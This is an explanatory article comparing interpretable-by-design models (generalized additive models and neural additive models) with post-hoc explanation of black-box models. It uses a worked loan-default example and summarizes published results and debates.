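# Neural networks built from additive feature modules, compared with explaining black-box models afterwards

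## The two ways of explaining a model, with a small credit example

A predictive model is a function that takes known facts about a case and returns an estimate of something unknown. Many models in banks and hospitals use data from tables. Each row is one case, such as a past loan, and each column is a feature, such as the borrower's debt-to-income ratio. Another column, the target, records the outcome, which in this example is whether the borrower defaulted (failed to repay). During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The trained model can then estimate the outcome of a new loan application.

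People who rely on such a score, or are harmed by it, often want to know how it was produced. A developer can restrict the model's form so that the explanation can be read directly from its parts, or train a model without that restriction and then use a separate method to work out which features mattered. Lenders used readable models long before neural networks became common. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), a paper on readable rules for financial decisions, describes the traditional credit scorecard, whose developers sort each characteristic of the borrower into a few ranges so that colleagues can understand and review the result.

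### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of many units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common function changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the features and the final output are called hidden layers. In a dense network, every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next.

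Neural networks use hidden layers because a single weighted sum cannot represent some very simple patterns. The textbook chapter *Multilayer Perceptrons* gives the example of "exclusive or", where the target is 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, is 1. A weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c would have to be positive for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But the scores in each pair add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, which cannot be both positive and negative.

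Two hidden neurons solve the problem. The first, h₁, is x₁ + x₂. The second, h₂, is x₁ + x₂ − 1 with negative values set to zero. The output h₁ − 2h₂ is 1 when exactly one feature is 1, and 0 otherwise. Each neuron uses both features, so no part of this network represents the effect of x₁ alone.

In a larger network this mixing happens at every layer. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, Molnar (2025) notes that one prediction can take millions of multiplications, far more than a person can follow. A black-box model is one that mixes its inputs so thoroughly that nobody can understand any part of it on its own.

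Besides its size, a dense network is hard to explain piece by piece because it has no natural boundaries to show where one piece ends and another begins. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) works through a dense network with 4 inputs, two hidden layers of 16 neurons each and 1 output, which has 4 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 1 = 336 connections. An analyst would have to find groups of connections whose function can be described separately, and there are 2³³⁶, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹, possible groups.

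That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a linear regression with 336 features has just as many subsets of coefficients, yet anyone can read each coefficient separately. The argument depends on the missing boundaries. Merry and colleagues therefore think that sparse networks, in which each neuron connects to only a few others, may well be explainable. They present their test as only a sufficient condition, so a network that fails it could still have an explanation.

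Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also applies the term "black box" to proprietary models, whose owners keep them secret. Publishing a model removes the secrecy but not the complexity. Customers could read a secret three-term formula once a company published it, but if the company published the weights of a large dense network, they still would not know how the network uses a late payment.

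### Reading the structure, or explaining afterwards

A model is interpretable by design when its developers restrict its structure so that people can inspect its parts directly. As Molnar puts it, the training algorithm searches only among readable models, such as linear formulas, short decision trees and lists of IF-THEN rules. Developers set this restriction before training, and it may exclude a model that fits the data better.

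A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model. Many such methods don't examine the model's internals. They change feature values in some rows of data, run the model on the changed rows and summarize how the outputs differ. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, three widely used post-hoc methods, each give every feature a number for its share in a prediction, though integrated gradients does need access to the network's internal derivatives. Because the explanation method is separate, the developer can choose the model for its accuracy and later replace either the model or the method without changing the other. But the explanation then has errors of its own, in addition to the model's. *FlagGAM* (2026), which proposes a rule-based readable model, says that a post-hoc explanation can support inspection but is not equivalent to a transparent prediction rule.

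Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, for example why the model gave this applicant a high risk of default. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all possible inputs. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) write that customers who want to understand a credit decision mostly need a local explanation, while developers, validators and regulators are more concerned with the global one. Both interpretable models and methods that explain a black box afterwards can provide either kind. A short decision tree is its own global explanation, and the branch that an applicant falls into is a local one. For a black box, an analyst can compute attributions for one applicant, or chart the average effect of a feature over thousands of applicants.

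Sources define "explainability" and "interpretability" differently, which matters to anyone reading a rule that requires a model to be explainable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings produced it. They note that NIST, the US standards agency, reverses these definitions. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) instead defines interpretability as insight into the data and explainability as insight into the model.

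### The generalized additive model

The best-known readable model that can still follow curved relationships is the generalized additive model. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, started from linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. They replaced each of those products with a smooth function of the feature:

F(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

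Here b is a constant, x₁ to xₘ are the features, and F is the model's score. Each function f is a module, and its plotted curve is called its shape function. A module's output can rise, level off and fall again as its feature increases, but it depends only on that feature. Neural additive models keep this formula and use a small neural network for each module.

Hastie and Tibshirani had a statistical reason for adding up separate functions. With one feature, a statistician can estimate a curve by averaging the outcomes of cases with similar values. With many features, hardly any cases are similar in all of them, so the averages have to include dissimilar cases. Fitting an additive model requires similarity in only one feature at a time. The original fitting procedure, called backfitting, fits a smooth curve in one feature to whatever the other functions leave unexplained, moves on to the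 next feature, and keeps cycling until the fit stops improving. Hastie and Tibshirani also wrote that the model "allows easier interpretations of the contributions of each variable".

They tried it on 306 patients who had breast cancer surgery at a Chicago hospital between 1958 and 1970, predicting whether each patient survived five years or longer from the patient's age, the year of the operation and the number of lymph nodes with cancer. Straight-line effects accounted for 7% of the deviance, a measure of how badly a model fits. Smooth curves accounted for 13%, a clear improvement that still left most of the differences in survival unexplained.

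Each function is centred to average zero over the data. Otherwise the heights of the curves would be arbitrary, because adding a constant to f₁ and subtracting it from f₂ changes both curves but no predictions, as Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) show in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. Centring removes this ambiguity but not all others. Hastie and Tibshirani had already warned that when features depend on one another, different sets of functions can produce the same predictions. Partly for that reason, Zhang and colleagues urge restraint in calling additive models interpretable.

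For a yes-or-no outcome, F cannot itself be the probability, because a sum of functions can be any number and a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. A link function connects the two. The usual choice is the log-odds. If p is the probability of default, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the model sets

F = ln(p/(1 − p)), so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−F)).

A score of 0 means even odds, or a probability of 50%. Positive scores give higher probabilities and negative scores lower ones. Hastie and Tibshirani give another reason for using this scale, which is that the overall frequency of the outcome affects only the constant, b. If defaults became more common, but the distribution of features within defaulters and within non-defaulters stayed the same, a lender could correct b and leave every curve unchanged.

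### One loan application

Suppose a lender scores applicants with an additive model of three features: the debt-to-income ratio (D), the number of late payments (L) and the years of credit history (Y). The model gives the log-odds of default as

F = −2.0 + f_D + f_L + f_Y

Each module's output averages zero over the lender's data. The lender refuses the loan when F is 0 or more. One applicant has a debt-to-income ratio of 45%, 2 late payments and 3 years of credit history. The table adds up the applicant's score, starting with the constant.

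| Part of the model | Contribution to F | F so far | Probability at that F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.0 | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| Debt-to-income ratio of 45% | +0.9 | −1.1 | 25.0% |
| 2 late payments | +1.2 | +0.1 | 52.5% |
| 3 years of credit history | +0.4 | +0.5 | 62.2% |

The final score is 0.5, which gives a default probability of about 62%, so the lender refuses the loan. The constant and the three contributions are a complete local explanation of the score. Late payments count most against this applicant. If either the debt module or the late-payment module had contributed its average of zero, the score would have dropped below 0 and the lender would have approved the loan. Without the +0.4 from the short credit history, the score would still be 0.1 and the lender would still refuse.

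The global explanation consists of the constant and the three full curves. An additive model has no other parts, so anyone who has these can score any applicant. The curves also show that two late payments add 1.2 to any applicant's score, whatever their debts or credit history, which a single case cannot show. A lender might doubt this, since late payments could be a worse sign in someone with heavy debts. A sum of single-feature functions cannot express such an interaction, for the same reason that a weighted sum cannot compute exclusive or.

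In log-odds, the credit history adds 0.4 wherever it comes in the sum. In probability, it adds 9.7 percentage points when it comes last, as in the table, but only 4.9 points when it comes straight after the constant (from 11.9% to 16.8%). So the lender cannot read "your short credit history raised your risk by ten points" off the model. Molnar makes a similar observation about logistic regression, the straight-line relative of this model. To state its effects as probabilities, an analyst has to do a further calculation after training, which is arguably a post-hoc explanation too. The constant, −2.0, is the average score in the lender's data, but 11.9% need not be the average probability of default, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities is curved.

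Published models use the same arithmetic. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, explains a prediction for one Titanic passenger as the sum of a constant, −0.010, and three components, 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. The total is about −1.92, and because this is below zero, the model correctly predicts that the passenger died. Each of Koike's components depends on two features, whereas each of the lender's modules uses only one.

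### Fidelity and auditability

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, regardless of whether the model is right about the world. The lender's model might overrate the danger of a short credit history, and "+0.4 for 3 years" would still be a faithful account of what it does. Merry and colleagues point out that an explainable model can be wrong.

The additive model's contributions have perfect fidelity because they are the numbers the model adds up. A post-hoc explanation doesn't have this guarantee. Rudin considers a simple stand-in model that agrees with a black box 90% of the time. It is then wrong 10% of the time, and someone reading a particular explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. A stand-in can also match the black box's predictions but give false reasons for them. For example, it might predict rearrest from race, which is correlated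 with age and criminal history, when the black box uses only age and criminal history.

Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must be unfaithful somewhere, since a perfectly faithful one would equal the original model and make the original redundant. This applies to a stand-in meant to replace the whole model, but not to narrower statements. "With no late payments, the model would have approved this application" can be exactly true of a black box, and the lender can check it by running the model again. Molnar therefore considers such explanations better suited to justifying a decision than LIME or SHAP.

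Readable models can also lose fidelity when their results are explained to the reader. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for comparing explanation methods, points out that someone still has to communicate the relevant result of an interpretable model. If the lender's letter mentions only the late payments, it leaves out more than half of what raised the score (1.3 of 2.5).

Auditability is how far an outsider can check, reproduce and challenge what a model does. An auditor who has the lender's constant and curves can recompute the 0.5, confirm that the refusal followed from the lender's own rule, and dispute the +0.4 with evidence about other borrowers with short histories. Auditability matters to financial supervisors in practice. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Swiss regulator FINMA, which found that some AI results cannot be understood, explained or reproduced, and so cannot be critically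 assessed.

An additive model can still be hard to audit. The lender could keep its curves secret or use too many of them. Merry and colleagues describe a regression with 10,000 features in which each coefficient is easy to explain, but an auditor learns almost nothing about the whole model from being told that "they all add up". Koike objects that in widely used additive models with pairwise terms, the fitted shapes are often so irregular, with sharp local jumps, that a specialist cannot compare them with what the field already knows.

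## Deciding whether to build the explanation into the model

A developer has to choose between a readable structure and an unrestricted one before training, because turning a dense network into an additive model means training a new model. The usual reasons for choosing the readable structure are that its explanations cannot misrepresent the model, that experts can check it before anyone relies on it, and that developers can build expert knowledge into it. Each reason depends on assumptions that may not hold for a particular project.

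### Reasons to restrict the structure

The argument from fidelity assumes that the explanation consists of the quantities the model actually uses and that the reader receives all of them. An additive model meets the first condition by construction, but the second depends on whether whoever writes the letter to the applicant includes every quantity.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to prefer simple models even when using post-hoc explanations. It compares what a person can work out about a model before and after receiving an explanation. Beforehand, the person knows one prediction and the class of functions the model belongs to, such as all decision trees. The explanation is informative if it narrows down what the model could predict for other cases. More exactly, there must be a positive probability that, on a random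 sample of cases, the functions in the class that match both the prediction and the explanation allow fewer combinations of predictions than those that match the prediction alone.

Common explanations fail this test when the class is unrestricted. The slope of a differentiable function at one point does not limit its values elsewhere, because the function can bend sharply in between. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values are just as uninformative for decision trees of any depth. Slopes become informative once the person knows that the function has low gradients and curvatures, and SHAP values become informative once the person knows that the tree is shallow. These proofs favour simple models, whether or not they are additive. A dense network would also qualify if its developer kept it smooth enough.

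Experts can check a readable model for faults before anyone uses it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, recounts the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have treated them less aggressively. In an additive model, the effect of asthma is a single term, and a doctor can notice that it has the wrong sign. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes readable models as allowing users to decide whether to trust them.

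Developers more often establish reliability by testing predictions on cases they held back from training. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that this test works as well for a black box as for a readable model, as long as future cases resemble the test cases. Using the pneumonia model would break that condition by changing how hospitals treat people with asthma. Post-hoc explanations can expose some faults too. Rudin accepts that such an explanation would have revealed one network's reliance on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicates the type of equipment and not the patient's condition.

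Developers can also impose expert knowledge as a constraint. The lender could require that f_L, the module for late payments, never falls as late payments increase. No other module uses late payments, so the developer can confirm the rule for every applicant by looking at the curve. In a dense network, late payments could raise one applicant's score and lower another's, and the developer would have to rule this out for every combination of the other features. But the constraint helps only if the expert is right. For example, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, note that higher income usually makes repayment more likely, but exceptionally high incomes may go with volatile self-employment.

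### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, developers should build readable models instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that stand-in models are unfaithful to the black boxes they explain, and that even an accurate explanation can leave out too much. For example, a saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced a network but doesn't show how the network used them. In one of Rudin's examples, the map explaining why a photo might show a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map explaining why it might show a flute.

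Other objections concern the people who use a black-box score. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to account for that themselves, and some may not know that the score omits it. COMPAS also requires more than 130 entries. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin compares COMPAS with a machine-learned list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

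COMPAS is an awkward example for choosing between an additive network and a dense one because, as Rudin acknowledges, experts designed it without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if the company published it. It is good evidence against secrecy and long questionnaires, but an additive network with 130 inputs would suffer from the same typing errors.

The argument also requires that accurate, readable models exist. Rudin expects them to because of the "Rashomon effect", the statistician Leo Breiman's name for how many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If the set of good models is large, it probably includes a readable one. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* why noise should make the set large. When outcomes are partly random, complicated models do worse on new cases, so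 developers have to choose from simpler ones, and a larger share of these perform about equally well. Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones, so some very simple models should be among the best.

This reasoning applies only when the data are noisy and a simple class of models can approximate the complicated one. Loan default data are noisy because two borrowers with identical records can have different outcomes, but object recognition is not, since a photo of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin accepts that this is why complex neural networks dominate vision and language, and recommends sparse additive models and decision trees for most noisy problems. Even for noisy problems, the argument makes it likely that a good readable model exists but does not show how to find it. In the 2018 article, Rudin concedes that the search can be computationally hard and requires expertise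 that many organizations lack.

### A template for choosing the restrictions

Developers can restrict a model in many different ways to make it readable. Sudjianto and Zhang, who both worked in model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, list eight properties for developers to consider in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021). The table adds the main drawback of each property.

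| Property | What it means | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additivity | The score is a sum of separate effects | The reader can study one effect at a time | The model misses interactions |
| Sparsity | The model uses few features or components | There is less to read and check | The developer may drop a useful feature |
| Linearity | Each effect is a straight line | One number describes the whole effect | The model misses effects that level off or reverse |
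| Smoothness | Effects have no sudden jumps | Similar cases get similar scores | The model blurs real thresholds |
| Monotonicity | An effect only rises or only falls | The model respects what experts expect | The model is wrong wherever the experts are |
| Visualizability | Each effect fits on a chart | The reader can see all of it | Effects of three or more features together are hard to include |
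| Projection | The model combines several features into a weighted sum and applies a curve to it | One curve captures a joint effect | The weighted sum may have no everyday meaning |
| Segmentation | Different groups of cases get different simple models | Effects can differ between groups | The reader has more models to study |

Projection and segmentation make a model more flexible, so Sudjianto and Zhang want developers to use them sparingly, with few features in each projection and few segments. The other properties mostly restrict the model, and the restrictions can be a poor fit for the problem. Rudin considers linearity too strict for criminal justice, where the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. Smoothness would be a mistake where the law sets a threshold. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues note that a lender may treat similar loan applicants aged 17 and 18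 differently because their legal capacity differs.

Sudjianto and Zhang rate models on each property from one to four stars. A model gets four stars if it satisfies the property automatically, three if a developer can easily impose the property, two if a developer can impose it roughly, and one if the model cannot satisfy it. They also give each model overall ratings for local and global interpretability.

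| Model | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized additive model | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| GAMI-Net, an additive network that also has modules for some pairs of features | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Decision tree | 4 | 2.5 |
| SIMTree, a decision tree with a small model at the end of each branch | 4 | 2.5 |
| Sparse ReLU network | 4 | 2.5 |

A ReLU network, whose neurons set negative sums to zero, divides the possible inputs into regions and applies a linear formula in each. A sparse one has fewer regions. The ratings reflect a difference between the designs. Understanding one prediction from a SIMTree or a sparse ReLU network takes only the formula for that case, but understanding the whole model means studying every region. An additive network uses the same curves for every input.

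The template is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking. Its stars are Sudjianto and Zhang's judgements, not measurements. They call the template "qualitative" and give no formula for combining the property ratings into an overall one. They also helped to develop GAMI-Net, SIMTree and the toolkit they use to interpret ReLU networks. The scale is also coarse. GAMI-Net gets the same overall ratings as an ordinary additive model, although its readers also have to study surfaces for pairs of features.

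### Reasons to leave the model unrestricted

Lipton objects that "interpretability" has no agreed meaning, so calling one model more interpretable than another is meaningless until the term is defined. In one sense, a model is transparent if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. In a second sense, every input, parameter and step must have an intuitive meaning. A third sense concerns training, such as whether it can be proved to lead to a unique solution. A neural additive model is only partly transparent in the second sense, because a lender can understand the curve for late payments but not the weights of the small network that produces it. Linear models aren't always more transparent, as the earlier example of a regression with 10,000 features shows.

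A readable model also needs readable features. If the lender's software compressed a borrower's records into an anonymous "component 7", the model could show how component 7 affects the score, but the borrower would learn nothing from it. Lipton observes that linear models often need heavily engineered features to perform as well as deep networks, which can work with nearly raw data. The developer then loses readable inputs to get a readable structure. The choice of features can even reverse an effect. The association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

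These problems make it hard to tell whether readable models are less accurate. *Improving Explanations* (2026) calls the question still contentious and reports one side's view that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is seldom observed in practice, largely because interpretability has no objective measure. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of public policy problems in which Andrew Bell and colleagues found that readable models were not inherently easier to explain.

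Post-hoc methods let developers use any architecture. They are also the only option for someone who has to explain a model already in use and cannot replace it. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies to Rudin and other critics that an explanation can help without reproducing the model's calculation. People rely on human experts' explanations even though these often do not match how the experts reached their judgements. The paper cites an experiment in which radiologists working with a black box identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when they also had saliency maps. It acknowledges that in other studies explanations made people rely too much on the model, or made the team's decisions worse. The radiology experiment compared the same black box with and without maps, so it shows that explanations can improve the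 use of a black box, but not that a black box with explanations beats a readable model.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that local explanations can reveal patterns that a global summary misses, and calls for researchers to validate them systematically.

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares the two routes from a regulator's point of view. In its economic model, a lender chooses a scoring function, and a regulator with somewhat different goals can understand only a simple description of it. The paper shows that requiring fully transparent models is inefficient if the two parties' goals are not too far apart and the best scoring function is complex enough. The regulator does better by allowing complex models and inspecting the features most likely to reveal the conflict of interest.

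One test used credit records with more than 500 features and trained models on over 200,000 borrowers. An unconstrained lender would have been 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority ones. Rules based on a general-purpose explanation cut the gap to 0.9 points, and rules based on an explanation aimed at group differences brought it close to zero. A very simple model reduced the gap by only 1 point and predicted default considerably worse. That model was a linear regression on a few variables, so the result is evidence against extreme simplicity but doesn't show how an additive network with flexible curves would have done.

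### What to settle before choosing

The choice depends first on the inputs. Restricting the model's structure is most promising for noisy tabular data whose columns mean something to the people who will read the explanation. Sudjianto and Zhang advise choosing features with a real meaning in practice, preferably ones whose direction of effect experts already know. A reader would learn little from an additive model of raw pixels or of columns whose meaning is unknown.

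The builder also needs to know who may challenge a decision and on what grounds. Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes of explanation. Justification shows that using the model at all is defensible, and is mainly for experts. Recourse tells people what to change to get a better decision next time. Contestation gives them grounds to have a past decision revoked. A counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the loan with $5,000 more income", is easy to produce for a black box and suits recourse, but it is a poor way to discover that the lender's data were wrong.

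Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues show that counterfactuals, LIME and similar explanations can at most reveal that the model makes an error somewhere near a loan applicant's case. To overturn the decision itself, the applicant needs evidence that equally good models disagree about the case, that the lender recorded a feature wrongly, or that the model did not account for some decisive fact.

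A readable model helps most when a feature has been recorded wrongly. Suppose the applicant with a score of 0.5 proves that one of the two late payments never happened. The lender's curve gives +1.2 for two late payments and +0.5 for one, so the score drops to −0.2 and the applicant now qualifies under the lender's rule. With a black box, the applicant would need the lender to run the model again. Neither kind of model shows by itself whether equally good models would give different results, or whether a fact outside the data should have changed the decision.

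The more harm an error could do, the more effort it is worth spending to build the explanation into the model. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model, and warns that the company selling a model often doesn't suffer from its mistakes. But a less accurate model also makes more errors, and Lipton cautions that insisting on transparent models to win doctors' trust could conflict with the longer-term aim of better health care. For debugging or exploring data, Günther and colleagues think that uninformative explanations may not be a big problem. Where the stakes are high and the loss of accuracy is unknown, a builder can voluntarily follow one of Rudin's policy proposals by also training a readable model and reporting its accuracy next to that of the black box.

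## Building one subnetwork per feature

The developer of an additive model must choose what kind of function each module will be. Hastie and Tibshirani used smooth curves, and later developers used collections of decision trees. The modules can also be neural networks, provided the developer removes the connections that would mix the features.

### The explainable neural network of 2018

Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*, proposed a network with three parts, which they called the xNN. A projection layer computes several weighted sums of the features. Each weighted sum goes into its own subnetwork, which has one input and one output and learns a curve called a ridge function. A final layer multiplies the output of each curve by a weight and adds up the results:

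f(x) = μ + γ₁h₁(β₁·x) + γ₂h₂(β₂·x) + … + γₖhₖ(βₖ·x)

Here β₁·x is one weighted sum of the features, h₁ is the curve applied to it, γ₁ is the weight of that curve and μ is a constant. During training, a penalty on the absolute values of the β and γ coefficients pushes many of them to zero, so each sum uses few features and unneeded subnetworks drop out of the model.

With enough subnetworks, this formula can approximate any function, including one with interactions. For example, the product of two features is a difference of two squares: x₃x₄ = ¼(x₃ + x₄)² − ¼(x₃ − x₄)². Vaughan and colleagues simulated data that included such a product, and training produced this kind of solution. One subnetwork gave the two features equal coefficients, another gave them coefficients with opposite signs, and both learned parabolas. The mean squared error on new cases was 0.0028, close to the minimum of 0.0025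 set by noise in the data.

The predictions are good, but a reader has to combine two parabolas mentally to find out what x₃ does. Plotting the effect of x₃ alone doesn't help, because when x₄ is zero the product is zero for every x₃, and the chart shows a flat line for a feature that matters. Even a single curve is hard to read if its input is a mixture of features. Suppose one subnetwork in the lender's model received 0.5 times the debt-to-income ratio plus 0.3 times the number of late payments. The effect of one more late payment would then depend on the applicant's debt-to-income ratio.

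In a simpler simulation, where three features had separate effects, the penalties left one feature in each active subnetwork, and the three learned curves matched the true ones. Developers can't count on this separation with real data, so later designs restricted each subnetwork to one feature.

### The neural additive model

In *Neural Additive Models* (2020), Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues gave each subnetwork a single feature and called the result a neural additive model (NAM). A 1999 design had the same structure, but its subnetworks typically had one hidden neuron each because someone had to inspect charts and add neurons by hand.

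1. Prepare the features. The developer turns categories into yes-or-no columns, rescales numbers to a common range such as 0 to 1, and decides how to represent missing values.
2. Give each feature its own subnetwork. Agarwal and colleagues used either three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 neurons or a single layer of 1,024 special units. A subnetwork with three layers has 6,401 adjustable numbers, so the lender's three would have 19,203. Nobody has to read these, because each subnetwork turns one number into one number and a chart can show the whole relationship.
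3. Add up the outputs and a constant. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, the sum is the log-odds.
4. Train all the subnetworks together. After each batch of cases, the algorithm measures the error of the whole sum and adjusts every subnetwork slightly to reduce it. Training stops when the error on separate validation cases stops improving. The R package *neuralGAM* instead uses backfitting, which fits one module at a time.
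5. Regularize, which means discouraging needless complexity. The developer adds penalties for large weights and for large module outputs, so that a module stays near zero unless the data justify an effect. During training, the algorithm can also switch off random neurons (dropout) or whole subnetworks (feature dropout).
6. Repeat the training on different random splits of the data and average the models. Agarwal and colleagues averaged 20 models in their accuracy tests. The average is still additive, because the ensemble's debt module is simply the average of the 20 debt modules.
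7. Centre each module by subtracting its average over the training data, and adjust the constant so that the average prediction matches the data.
8. Plot each curve, with a thin line for every model in the ensemble and shading for how many training cases have each value. Where the lines fan out over a pale background, the models had few cases to learn from.

The charts don't show why a pattern exists or what would happen if someone intervened, for example by lowering a patient's blood pressure.

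### Sharp jumps and the ExU unit

A feature's real effect can jump at certain values, often because people act on thresholds. In the NAM that predicts deaths in intensive care, the risk rises as systolic blood pressure climbs above normal, but drops a little at 175, 200 and 225. Agarwal and colleagues think that doctors probably begin more aggressive treatment at these levels. A smooth curve would give the wrong risk on both sides of each threshold and hide a pattern that a doctor might want to question.

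Ordinary subnetworks tend to smooth out such jumps. A sharp jump requires a very large weight, and training changes weights in small steps. The paper therefore introduced the exp-centred unit, or ExU:

h(x) = f(e^w · (x − b))

The unit learns w and b, and f is its activation function. The unit's slope depends on e^w, so a small change in w can change the slope a lot: increasing w from 3 to 4 raises it from about 20 to about 55. The researchers also capped the output of f, using a cap of 1 in their main experiments. With that cap and w = 4, the output rises from 0 to 1 within 0.018 of b and is flat everywhere else.

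The paper tests ExU units on artificial data with 100 evenly spaced values of x. Each value had its own random probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and 100 yes-or-no outcomes were drawn with that probability. A network with 1,024 ordinary neurons learned a fairly smooth curve, while one with 1,024 ExU units followed the jumps much more closely. Because neighbouring probabilities were unrelated, the test shows that ExU units can fit jagged data, but it does not show that they can separate real jumps from noise. The paper therefore recommends strong regularization.

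Later evidence has mostly gone against ExU units. *Higher-order Neural Additive Models* (2022) argues that they cannot learn from negative inputs when f sets negative values to zero. That derivation leaves out b. With b included, a unit cannot learn from inputs below b, which differs from unit to unit. *DNAMite* (Van Ness, Block and Udell, 2024) reports a more serious problem, found by comparing learned curves with the known true curves in simulated data. Ordinary NAM curves were too smooth, and ExU units made them even less accurate. Zhang and colleagues also cite follow-up work in which ordinary neurons appeared to do better.

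### The original results

Agarwal and colleagues compared NAMs with other models on four datasets: deaths in intensive care (MIMIC-II), fraudulent card transactions (Credit), house prices in California districts, and FICO credit scores. For the two yes-or-no outcomes they reported AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking. For prices and credit scores they reported the root-mean-square error (RMSE), where lower is better. The other models included explainable boosting machines, which are additive models built from decision trees, and XGBoost, which also uses trees but isn't restricted to an additive form.

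| Model | MIMIC-II (AUC) | Credit (AUC) | California Housing (RMSE) | FICO (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Dense neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

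NAMs clearly beat regression on three of the four datasets and roughly matched the tree-based additive models on all four. On the fraud data, the differences were small compared with the variation between test runs. The dense network's error on house prices was 12% lower than the NAM's, so the additive restriction did reduce accuracy there. ExU units made little difference on the intensive-care data but improved the fraud score from about 0.974 to 0.980.

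The more distinctive result was that people could find both plausible effects and data problems in the curves. The intensive-care model gave patients with AIDS a lower risk of death, which doctors considered probably correct because AIDS is a relatively treatable reason for admission. The curve for a measure of how well oxygen passes into the blood dropped suddenly at 332. Most patients had no measurement, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. Doctors often skip the test for patients whose oxygen uptake seems healthy, so the drop reflected the low risk of untested patients, not the effect of a reading of 332.

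Neural modules can also share what they learn between tasks, which is difficult with boosted trees. On six simulated tasks that had some curves in common, a NAM trained on all of them together had a 34% lower mean squared error than separate NAMs.

### What later designs changed

A separate network for each feature becomes expensive when there are hundreds of features. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, replaced the separate networks with a single one that has one input and, usually, 100 outputs. Each output is a basis function, and every module is a weighted sum of the same basis functions:

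fᵢ(xᵢ) = aᵢ₁h₁(xᵢ) + aᵢ₂h₂(xᵢ) + … + aᵢ,₁₀₀h₁₀₀(xᵢ)

Only the weights a differ between features. The model is still additive, because each module uses only its own feature. The shared network has 62,820 adjustable numbers, but each extra feature adds 101, compared with 6,402 in a NAM. The two designs are about equal in size at 10 features. On a FICO dataset with 39 features, the neural basis model had 68,000 adjustable numbers to the NAM's 262,000 and processed cases 6.7 times as fast. It also predicted better on every dataset where the researchers trained both, though often only slightly. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that selects features during training, which further reduces the computation both designs need.

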